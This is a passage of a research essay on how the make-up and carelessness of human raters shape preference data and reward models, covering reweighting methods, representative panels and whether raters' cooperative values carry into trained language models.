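Groups of raters can differ greatly yet account for little of the variation in labels, because most items are clear-cut. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variation in sexism labels on tweets to the tweets themselves, leaving 8 percent for demographics and everything else. Annotators' age and gender made no significant difference, but the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times the odds for a white annotator.

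The effect of such a ratio depends on how many white annotators call a tweet sexist. If 1 percent do, the ratio implies that about 5 percent of Black annotators do, and if 99 percent do, it implies 99.8 percent. But if 20 percent do, it implies 58 percent of Black annotators, which is enough to reverse the majority. These annotators judged tweets rather than AI answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no judgment.

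### Individual tastes

Groups explain little of people's preferences. Two 2026 studies found that individual tastes also add little to the preferences people share.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back almost two years later. Each compared four AI models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first reply. A model with no advantage would win 25 percent of the time.

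| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Standard Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama model trained on all PRISM participants' choices | 28.5% |
| Llama model trained to adapt to each participant's own choices | 31.8% |
| Llama model given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on everyone's choices produced most of the improvement. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's choices. The model that received a description of the participant did worst, largely because its replies were shorter. In some cases the description contained only basic facts such as age, gender and employment, so the result gives developers little reason to tailor replies to a user's demographics.

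Participants also weren't entirely consistent. After each set of conversations they scored and ranked the four models, but they ranked the model they had scored highest first only 69 percent of the time, so some of what looks like individual taste is noise.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual tastes in both PRISM and Community Alignment. They fitted a reward model in which each person's score for a reply is a shared score plus a personal adjustment, then tested it on choices not used in the fitting. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted 67 percent of choices, compared with 64 percent for an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, the personal part didn't reliably improve predictions either.

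The method can find strong personal tastes. When the researchers added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, so that half of the users favoured what the others disliked, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker tastes, or tastes of a different form, could still exist. For example, someone might want short recipes but long explanations of medical tests, which a single personal adjustment may not capture. Their main test on Community Alignment also used only 200 people and English-language choices alone.

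They also found an error in the code for an earlier personalization method. The code stored chosen replies as plain text and rejected ones with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply from the punctuation. Fixing the error lowered the method's accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent. A high score on such data therefore doesn't always show that a model has learned what people want.

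### AI models in place of missing raters

A developer who can't recruit a missing group might use an AI model to simulate its answers. In the PRISM-X study, GPT-4o simulated each participant from their profile. The results closely matched the group's overall preferences among the four models. But even when given a participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite only 40 percent of the time.

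Saakyan and colleagues had four AI models predict how raters from different cultures would judge harmful content. On the dataset that covered all four groups of countries, the models did not consistently beat a rule of calling everything unsafe. The models in both studies were small or are now outdated, so current models may do better.

AI models can also agree more with one pool of raters than another. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowd workers 4 to 7 points more often than with experts. A company that validated its judge against crowd labels would overestimate how well the judge matches expert opinion.

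A gap between AI and human preferences also appears outside rating tasks. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked AI models to write answers that would attract more votes on question-and-answer sites such as Quora. The models added more explicit reasoning, while popular human-written answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression. Votes on public posts depend on other readers and visibility, so this is only indirect evidence about paid raters.

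### When the group matters most

When one reply is clearly better, preferences depend more on the replies than on who rates them. If a user asks how to convert miles to kilometres and one reply gets the arithmetic wrong, careful raters in Boston and Brasília should choose the same reply. Hiring raters from more countries would add little here, but hiring raters who can check the answer would help.

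When both replies are acceptable and differ mainly in style, much of the disagreement between raters probably comes from individual differences and noise. If so, adding more raters per item would help more than recruiting a particular mix of nationalities. Age is a partial exception, since HUMAINE found that younger and older people preferred different models in everyday conversation.

Which group raters belong to matters most when the replies are similar in quality but reflect different values, and opinion within each group is not too evenly split. In the datasets on harmful content, religion and sexuality are examples of topics where this happens. One dataset includes a comment praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Of the raters from secular countries that value self-expression, 11 of 15 judged it hateful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular countries that give more weight to security.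 The exact shares are uncertain because there were so few raters.

The inheritance question probably belongs here too, but none of these datasets shows how much groups disagree about what the brother is owed, and their cultural dimensions don't measure family duty directly.

A developer could save money by recruiting several groups only for culturally sensitive items. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small AI models to distinguish these items from ones that every group considered safe. The better model was moderately accurate, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It would miss some sensitive items, but it only has to flag those on which groups might disagree, and people from those groups can then judge them.

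## How rater errors and rater selection reach the reward model

Developers fitting a reward model usually can't tell which labels came from careful raters, or whether the raters resemble the people the system will serve. Careless clicking mostly makes the differences between the model's scores too small, while a skewed pool of raters can lead the model to score the wrong reply higher.

### Random answering

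Suppose a share p of attentive raters prefer reply A. A share a of the pool is attentive, a share g clicks at random, and a share f always picks whichever reply comes first. If the company shuffles the order of the replies, A comes first half the time, so the share of labels favouring A is:

a × p + g/2 + f/2

Because the three shares add up to 1, this equals ½ + a × (p − ½). This is the earlier effort model with the attentive share in place of the share of pairs read. Careless raters pull the result towards 50 percent but never past it, so the reply that most attentive raters prefer is still chosen more often.

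The table applies the formula to a pair where 80 percent of attentive raters prefer A. It uses the shares that Gupta and colleagues estimated in 2021 from the games with an obviously better choice. The last column is the score difference that the Bradley–Terry model would learn from many labels.

| Pool | Attentive | Random | Always first | Labels favouring A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
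| Everyone attentive | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Laboratory | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0% | 76% | 1.14 |
| Prolific | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 74% | 1.05 |
| MTurk | 40.6% | 51.2% | 8.2% | 62% | 0.50 |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody has shown that people who ignore the payoffs in a game also ignore the replies in a rating task, and companies often screen their raters.

If the company doesn't shuffle the replies, rater errors can reverse which one the labels favour. Suppose 55 percent of attentive raters prefer A, and A always comes second. Raters who always pick the first reply never choose A. With the MTurk figures, only 48 percent of labels would then favour A (0.406 × 0.55 + 0.256). The same reversal would happen for any pair on which between 50 and 60 percent of attentive raters prefer the second reply. Shuffling takes almost no effort and removes the problem.

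Random answering also shrinks large score differences proportionally more than small ones. Suppose 99 percent of attentive raters reject a reply because it gives a dangerous dose of a medicine. The score difference should be 4.60, but with the MTurk figures it is 0.84. A style improvement that 80 percent of attentive raters like should add 1.39 but adds 0.50. If these effects are additive, it should take four such improvements to outweigh the dangerous dose, but with these labels two are enough. The reward model would still rank each pair correctly when the replies differ in only one way.

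More labels help a developer find out which reply the majority of attentive raters prefer, although a pool like MTurk's would need about six times as many as a fully attentive pool (1/0.406²). More labels don't restore the size of the difference, so the developer also needs to estimate the share of raters who are attentive. The MTurk labels exceed 50 percent by 12 points, and dividing that by 0.406 gives the original 30 points.

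### Reward models trained on altered labels

To test how incorrect labels affect reward models, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 10 to 50 percent of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. Reversing a label does twice as much damage as choosing one at random, so the MTurk figures correspond to swapping about 30 percent of labels and the Prolific figures to about 10 percent.

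Swapping 10 percent of the labels made the smaller of two reward models only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting unaltered labels. Even with 30 percent swapped, its accuracy stayed above 61 percent. The average score difference shrank much faster, falling by half when Wu swapped 16 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. The formula predicts that a difference of 1.39 would halve at 22 percent, which is between the two results.

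A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the damage. In another test, Wu used the altered reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 requests, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50 percent. Yet every altered model scored its own picks higher when it had more replies to choose from.

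Real training can also introduce biases when the labels contain little information about quality. Swapping half of the labels removed all of that information. The formula predicts no difference between replies in this case, but the smaller model still tended to score longer replies higher (rank correlation 0.39).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles random clicking by raters. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7 percent, and replacing all of them left it near chance. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult conversations, perhaps because the better reply is clearer in safety questions.

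Developers who skip the reward model, as in direct preference optimization, may have less protection from rater errors. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), that method's accuracy fell rapidly as the researchers reversed more labels. Methods designed to tolerate errors did better, especially the paper's own, which estimates how likely each label is to be reversed.

That likelihood probably varies between pairs, but the formula above assumes raters are equally attentive to all of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, and estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. That figure doesn't measure carelessness. If 61 percent of careful people preferred one reply in every pair, and the dataset recorded one person's choice for each, about 39 percent of labels would go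 against the majority without anyone making a mistake.

Errors on close pairs can be especially harmful. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that the original reward model scored closest together, the reward signal nearly vanished, but swapping the 30 percent scored furthest apart left it mostly intact. Careless clicking is less harmful because it would leave the labels on close pairs evenly split instead of reversing them.

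An experiment by Wu suggests that a rater's sensible explanation is weak evidence of a considered choice, so asking for explanations may not catch mistakes. Fifty people on Prolific each chose between two replies 20 times. After four of these choices, Wu presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9 percent of 200 cases. One person had chosen a reply linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Some participants may have noticed the switch without mentioning it, since 40 percent showed some awareness of it during or after the task. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless.

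### A skewed pool

Even careful raters can put the wrong reply first if their pool doesn't represent the public. Suppose 60 percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people prefer reply A to reply B. If 80 percent of the raters are young, A gets 54 percent of the choices (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3). In a public that is 40 percent young, 42 percent would prefer A (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3). The reward model scores A higher by 0.16 in log-odds, when it should score B higher by 0.32.

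Collecting more labels from the same pool makes this error harder to notice. With labels from 50 different raters, an estimate of 54 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 68 percent, which includes the public's 42 percent. With 10,000 raters, the interval narrows to 53 to 55 percent, and the developer would be confident in the wrong answer.

Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. It shows that in a close contest, if a biased sample remains the same fraction of the population, its error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

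Unrepresentative selection has biased surveys much larger than most rater pools. Two very large American surveys overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by more than ten percentage points, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), while a poll of about 1,000 people that selected respondents more carefully did better. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

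*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes a similar comparison with Indian vaccination records. Estimates from one survey with a median sample of 25,000 were about as inaccurate as those from a random sample of two people.

Such surveys can still be useful. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American study, argues that no single number can summarize whether a survey suits every purpose. One of the large surveys was as useful as thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week from a random sample for deciding how to divide resources between regions. A skewed rater pool may similarly be good enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last one, as long as the skew affects both models equally, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the public prefers A.

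### Careless raters in one group

Random answering can also change which of two replies wins if it is more common in one group of raters. Suppose the pool matches the public, with 40 percent young raters and 60 percent older ones. Careful young raters choose A 60 percent of the time and careful older raters 30 percent, but half of all raters click at random. If carelessness is equally common in both groups, A gets 46 percent of the labels and B still wins. If all the careless raters are older, five sixths of the older raters click at random, and the older group chooses A about 47 percent of the time. A's overall share rises to 52 percent (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.467), and A wins.

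Careless raters add equal votes to both sides, so the attentive raters determine the decision. Four fifths of them are young, so the older group has in effect lost most of its votes. Shuffling the replies and collecting more labels wouldn't fix this.

If the company removes the careless raters, the remaining pool is 80 percent young and A gets 54 percent, the same as in the skewed pool above. Screening removes the noise and reveals the age skew, which the company can then correct by giving the remaining older raters more weight. The company must screen before reweighting because the unscreened pool already matches the public by age, so reweighting it by age would change nothing.

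Real surveys suggest that carelessness is unevenly distributed. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) warns that polls of people who volunteer to take online surveys are particularly unreliable for young and Hispanic adults. According to Pew, "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward, disproportionately claim to belong to these groups. In a 2023 comparison with benchmarks, errors for the two groups averaged nearly twice those for the general population.

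Some of these respondents may have lied about their age or ethnicity because researchers seek out young and Hispanic participants. This makes reweighting risky. If a company has few young Hispanic raters and triples the weight of each, it also triples the weight of anyone who falsely claims to be one.

### Post-stratification

The standard correction for a skewed sample is post-stratification, which means reweighting people so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Each person's weight is:

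weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

In the skewed pool, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each older rater a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The share favouring A becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = 42 percent, the same as in the public. But the weighted result depends heavily on a few older raters, so 1,000 weighted raters provide about as much information as 500 unweighted raters from a pool that matches the public.

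*A causal inference framework for poststratification* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for the method to work. First, within each group, whether someone is in the sample must be unrelated to their answer. For example, older raters must answer like older people in general. Second, the sample must include someone from every group. Third, being in the sample must not change people's answers.

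The first condition is the hardest to check. Suppose older people who do paid tasks online have preferences closer to those of younger people, so that 50 percent of them prefer A, compared with 30 percent of older people in general. Then 58 percent of the skewed pool prefers A, and reweighting lowers this only to 54 percent, while the figure for the public is 42 percent. Researchers could not detect the remaining error from the labels.

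Raters may also violate the third condition. A rater who has followed a company's guidelines through hundreds of comparisons may have learned to judge replies as the company does, rather than as other people of the same age would. Reweighting can't undo this training, which is a problem if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

A weighting variable helps only if it is related to the answers. Reweighting Caltech students by gender and race, for example, left most of the gap between them and the public. A sample can also be biased even if reweighting barely changes the estimate. Oh and colleagues reweighted 10,030 Korean adults by age and sex, which changed the estimated share of smokers from 25.7 to 26.5 percent. If smokers were less willing than others of their age and sex to join the study, the weighted figure would still be too low.

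Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the idea on models that detect offensive language. They started with 3,000 tweets that many people had labelled, and simulated a population in which half were quicker than the rest to call a tweet offensive. In one training set, the less sensitive type supplied two thirds of the labels. In another, they duplicated labels from the more sensitive type until each type supplied half, which has the same effect as doubling those labels' weight.

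The skewed labels hardly changed how often the models' yes-or-no classifications were correct, but they made the predicted probabilities less accurate. For example, a model might predict that 40 percent of people would find a tweet offensive when the true figure was 50 percent. These errors grew as the two types became more different, and duplication almost eliminated the errors. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, duplication made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to help on the tweets that divided people most.

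This fits the example of A and B, in which the skewed pool changes the winner only because opinion is fairly evenly divided. The simulation was also an easy test for the method, because Eckman and colleagues knew each simulated person's type and made type the only cause of disagreement. With real raters, they recommend first identifying the characteristics that affect both people's labels and their willingness to do the work, then collecting data on those characteristics and using it to calculate weights.

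The developer must also choose which population's preferences should guide the training, and statistics can't settle that choice. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed American AI users through Prolific and weighted the sample to match the country's AI users instead of all adults. Since AI use rises with education and falls with age, the two populations differ considerably. In the example, A gets 42 percent of the public's choices, but 51 percent of the users' choices if 70 percent of the system's users are young.

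### Carrying results between populations

Post-stratification works when each group answers the same way in the rater pool as in the public, and only the groups' relative sizes differ. To judge whether that is plausible, a researcher needs a theory of why the two populations differ. Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath developed a causal framework for this purpose in cross-cultural research. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* draws guidelines from this framework. Under these guidelines, researchers first state what they want to know and about whom, and how the populations differ. They then draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and use it to work out whether their data can answer the question.

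The simplest diagram for raters has one arrow, from age to the choice between replies. If the rater pool differs from the public only in age, the developer can estimate the preferences of each age group and weight them by that group's share of the public. *Bridging theory and data* describes this kind of step, where researchers combine a model of how behaviour arises with data on a separate target population.

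A second diagram might add an arrow from experience with AI to the choice. If raters have more of that experience than other people of the same age, the developer would have to measure experience in both populations and reweight by it as well as by age. In a third diagram, the effect of age itself differs between populations. For example, older Kenyans may favour the brother in the inheritance example while older Americans don't. No reweighting of Kenyan raters by age would then reproduce American preferences, so the developer would need some American labels.

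*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives formal rules for determining whether researchers can work out an effect in a target population from an experiment in another population, and which measurements they need from each. Its "selection diagrams" mark where the two populations differ. *Transporting* explains that researchers call applying results to a target population transportability when that population is partly or wholly separate from the one they sampled, and generalizability when the sample came from it. Applying labels from Kenyan raters to American users is a problem of transportability.

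The same reasoning applies to how raters respond to a treatment. Suppose checking raters' work raises the share of careful labels by 10 percentage points among younger raters and 2 points among older ones. The average effect would be 8.4 points in a pool that is 80 percent young and 5.2 points in one that is 40 percent young. A company could predict the second figure from a trial in the first pool if age were the only relevant difference. But the prediction would be wrong if raters in the first pool worked harder because they feared losing their only income, while those in the second had other jobs.

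The framework is most useful for showing what a claim about another population assumes, but researchers have to supply the assumptions themselves. A researcher who leaves income out of the diagram, for example, will get a precise answer that may be wrong.

### Training on a representative panel

A developer can also choose a representative group from the raters it already has. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed sortition, or selection by lot, from citizens' assemblies. They used the international PRISM dataset, which records raters' backgrounds, and set quotas to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

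A computer program designed a lottery over all the panels of 145 people that met the quotas. It made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, so that people from scarce groups weren't left out unnecessarily. For the "hard panel", Sana and colleagues drew one panel from the lottery and trained only on its members' choices. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of selection.

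They compared these with training on all of PRISM, training on PRISM's own US-representative subset, and no training. All five models started from the same Llama model, and the training used direct preference optimization. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on in the Collective Constitutional AI project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the five models' answers to every question five times. In the table, a model gets 4 points for coming first and 0 for coming last.

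| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The model trained on the hard panel beat the one trained on all of PRISM 62 percent of the time, while the model trained on the soft panel beat it only 52 percent. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models, though the soft panel's lead over all of PRISM was smaller.

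Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produced models closer to the public's values, but their results support this only weakly. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average of the hard panel's objective over all the panels that the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause of the improvement, the two panels should therefore have done about equally well. The hard panel's advantage was much larger, which suggests that something else contributed.

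One possible explanation is that repetition may have made the hard-panel model better at answering questions in general, since the Llama models hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. All the models had the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the model that used all of PRISM was trained on each one twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel and US-subset models with fewer steps, and the order stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps. However, the hard-panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

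The results could also be due to luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. Their margins of error cover variation in the judge's rankings but not variation between panels. The study didn't train on several random groups of 145 raters without quotas, which would have helped separate the effect of representativeness from those of repetition and luck.

The soft panel is a fairer test because it used the same comparisons as the full dataset, but its advantage is also hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues gave each rater in the soft panel a total weight that didn't depend on how many comparisons they made, whereas raters who made more comparisons counted for more in the full dataset. This change alone may explain some of the panel's two-point advantage over an even split.

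The hard panel matched the United States on the seven characteristics, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from there, and 27 took part from the UK. The method therefore assumes that a British or Chilean rater answers like an American of the same age, religion and education. Repeated rankings by the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed well with each other, but this does not show that the Americans who wrote the principles would have ranked the answers the same way.

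### Keeping disagreement in the model

All of these corrections still reduce a divided public to one number. In the example, the reward model scores B 0.32 higher than A, even though 60 percent of younger people prefer A. A model that kept the groups separate would score A 0.41 higher than B for younger people and 0.85 lower for older people. The developer could then offer both replies, look for a third that both groups accept, or decide openly to follow the majority.

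The group adjustments that Petrova and colleagues used for HUMAINE work partly in this way, since they show where younger and older people disagree and also give a ranking for the whole population. However, sharing data between groups pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. The adjustments also cover only the characteristics the researchers recorded, so disagreements within an age group remain hidden.

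Other methods keep disagreement without using demographics. Eckman and colleagues trained models on every person's label instead of the majority verdict, so the models could predict what share of people would find a tweet offensive. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement among raters as a sign of how strongly people prefer one reply, assuming that a 9–1 split reflects a clearer difference than a 6–4 split. It also tests response times and raters' own reports of how strongly they feel. Agreement is an imperfect measure of strength because nine people may each have only a slight preference.

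These methods need several labels per pair or good information about the raters, and careless work can distort their results. With the MTurk figures, a pair on which every attentive rater agreed would appear to split the pool 70 to 30. A developer who treated that split as real would preserve a disagreement that didn't exist, so developers need to estimate raters' attention before they can interpret their differences.

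## Whether raters' cooperative values reach the trained model

Raters' generosity can affect a trained model only if generous raters choose different replies than other raters do and that difference persists through training. The studies of games, labels and reward models described so far each cover only part of this process.

### What a decisive test would need

In a decisive test, several hundred raters would play dictator, trust and public goods games for real money, more than once to reduce noise. They would then all label the same pairs of replies, including many that, like the inheritance example, differ mainly in how generous the advice is. The researchers would divide the raters into a more cooperative and a less cooperative half, train one model on each half's labels, and compare the two models' advice and play in games.

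The raters in the two halves would need to be equally attentive and similar in age and education, and the models would need equal numbers of labels and training steps. The researchers should also train models on several random halves of the pool to learn how much two models differ by chance. They should then repeat the test with detailed guidelines, because the guidelines may override raters' own values.

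A search found no study of whether raters' cooperative values reach the trained model. The closest match was *Value Imprint* (2024), in which five researchers classified the values expressed in 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Their classifications describe the text the raters judged and don't measure how generous the raters were.

Even a small difference between the halves could matter. Suppose 55 percent of the more cooperative raters prefer the reply that proposes a share for the brother, compared with 45 percent of the less cooperative ones. The Bradley–Terry model would score that reply 0.2 higher than the other in the first case and 0.2 lower in the second. In the standard theory of this kind of training, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, summarize, the best possible model gives each reply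 a probability proportional to:

probability before training × exp(score/β)

Here β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the first model would propose a share 88 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. But if 90 percent of the first model's raters and 80 percent of the second's preferred the reply that proposes a share, both models would give it almost every time. Raters' values should therefore matter most on questions where raters are almost evenly split. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, so the gap between the models could be smaller.

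*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) supports the last step of the path, from training data to how a model plays games. Researchers trained GPT-4o on either "rational" or "moral" preferences, and the resulting models largely played accordingly. But the researchers specified those preferences themselves, which gives a much clearer signal than raters' choices between two pieces of advice.

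The same study shows why a test should use several wordings. Before this training, GPT-4o's cooperation rate in one part of a prisoner's dilemma fell from 95 to 2 percent when the researchers refined the prompt. That part was apparently its response to a partner who had defected.

### Models' advice and the judgments of 550 raters

The closest evidence on advice comes from Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and turned them into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions. For each request, ten people from a pool of 550 judged which action was preferable, and 25 AI models each answered 20 times.

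Where raters were evenly split, a model still gave the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time on average. Ten models from different families also gave matching recommendations at least 83 percent of the time, so a user who switched to another assistant would usually get the same advice. The formula above predicts this kind of one-sidedness, though other parts of training could also produce it.

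Some models also went against a clear majority. When eight of the ten raters agreed on an action, even the strongest models recommended the other one in roughly 15 to 20 percent of cases. In another case, nine of the ten raters advised a manager to hide their fear of layoffs from a worried team, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. Some of these mismatches may come from having only ten raters. If 60 percent of the public prefers an action, at least eight of ten raters will choose it about one time in six, so the raters can agree strongly on a question that divides the public.

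Taubenfeld and colleagues report that raters' support for the traits was similar across demographic groups. Raters from the United States, England and elsewhere each chose the empathetic action 42 percent of the time, and men and women differed by 2 points. The largest age gap was in empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time and older groups chose it 41 or 42 percent of the time. If raters each did a similar amount of work, the youngest group had only about 85 people, so this gap is uncertain.

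As with the ratings of harmful content, similar averages can hide disagreements about particular cases. Nearly all the raters were American or British, so the study provides little evidence about other countries.

The study doesn't test whether raters' values reach models, because these 550 people didn't supply the models' training labels. It also didn't measure generosity, although some empathy statements concern putting other people's needs first. But its method would suit a decisive test, because it examines models' advice instead of asking them about their values. The models' descriptions of themselves didn't predict their advice well. All 25 rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, yet on questions where raters disagreed, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

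### Language models in cooperation games

Some models cooperate far more than people do. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 96 percent in a public goods game. In most of the human samples described earlier, between a third and two thirds of players cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, cooperated only 16 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 20 percent in the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games. These models are several generations old, so the results don't show how current ones would play.

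A model's cooperation can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Three larger models, including Llama-3-70B, cooperated in every round when asked only to name an action. When asked to reason first, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time. The constant cooperation also disappeared when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. A person who cares about a partner's earnings should still care when the actions have different names, so this behaviour is weak evidence of anything like generosity.

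To find out what preference training adds, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for seven families of open models, testing each at three stages: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; the model after training on example answers; and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

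The table shows how often the models cooperated in three of the games, averaged over different payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their own payoff. The last column shows how the final stage of training changed cooperation in a single decision with no history.

| Game | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training | Effect of last stage on a single decision |
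|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% | +8.6 points |
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | 54% | 14% | 10% | −1.7 points |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% | +2.7 points |

In repeated play, the trained models cooperated much less than the base models, the opposite of what one would expect if training simply made models kinder. Most of the drop happened during training on example answers, before any training on preferences. People may have written some of those examples, so their values could have shaped the models at that stage too, but not through choosing between replies.

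Base models' high cooperation rates may partly reflect random choice rather than generosity. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 54 percent of the time whether giving produced large or small benefits for the others, which is close to what random choice would produce. Random choice can't explain everything, since base models volunteered 76 percent of the time and did so less often as the cost rose. But part of the fall in cooperation after training may mean that the trained models understood the games better.

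The 8.6-point gain in the public goods game is the best sign that preference training can make a model more cooperative. The gain varied between model families, and the seven results imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. But none of the other six games showed a clear change in single decisions, and the gain disappeared in repeated play. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, so they may reward a generous first move without seeing how the model behaves after a partner fails to cooperate.

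Even this gain can't be traced to human raters. In one of the seven model families, Tülu 3, another AI model supplied preference ratings. Later training can also change cooperation without new preference labels. Liu and colleagues followed one family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages and found that cooperation rose again when it was trained to follow instructions after its preference training.

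### Where generous behaviour could come from

A company's written guidelines could make a model generous even if its raters are not. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. If the company asks raters to favour considerate advice, a rater who keeps all the money in a dictator game can still follow that instruction.

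Models could also learn to cooperate from their training text, before anyone labels a reply. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the internal signal favouring cooperation, like the models' choices, depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Text on the internet often presents cooperation as good and defection as bad, which might explain the words' strong effect. Differences between model families also suggest that preference training isn't the only influence. In *M-CARE* (2026), the small models Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B each achieved mutual cooperation throughout their ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B achieved it only 53 percent of the time.

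A third possibility is that raters reward replies that sound kind, whether or not they would act that way themselves. Shapira and colleagues argue that training favours behaviour that raters approve of, which can differ from what people do. They tested how well 120 base models and their trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where people have no history to react to, the trained versions predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons.

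These results show that training changes which human behaviour a model predicts well, but they are only indirect evidence about the effect of raters' approval. In the one-shot games, the trained models' predictions were closer to those of standard game theory, which predicts defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Raters who reward kindness should push a model towards cooperation. Training on textbook problems with correct answers seems at least as likely as raters' approval to explain the one-shot result.

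Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar shift across psychology. In data from 208,021 participants, models predicted people's choices slightly less well after training as assistants. In the Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But when some of the same researchers trained a model called Centaur on people's choices in experiments, it became better at predicting choices in new ones. Training can therefore pass on how people behave if the data record behaviour, but preference labels record what people approve of in someone else's reply.

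Comparing models trained on each half of the pool could help separate these explanations. If raters reward kind words regardless of their own generosity, the two models should be equally generous. If the guidelines are responsible, any difference between the models should shrink as the instructions become more detailed. If the tendency comes from text used in earlier training, it should appear before training on either half's labels.

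### A model trained on a crowd and tried with the public

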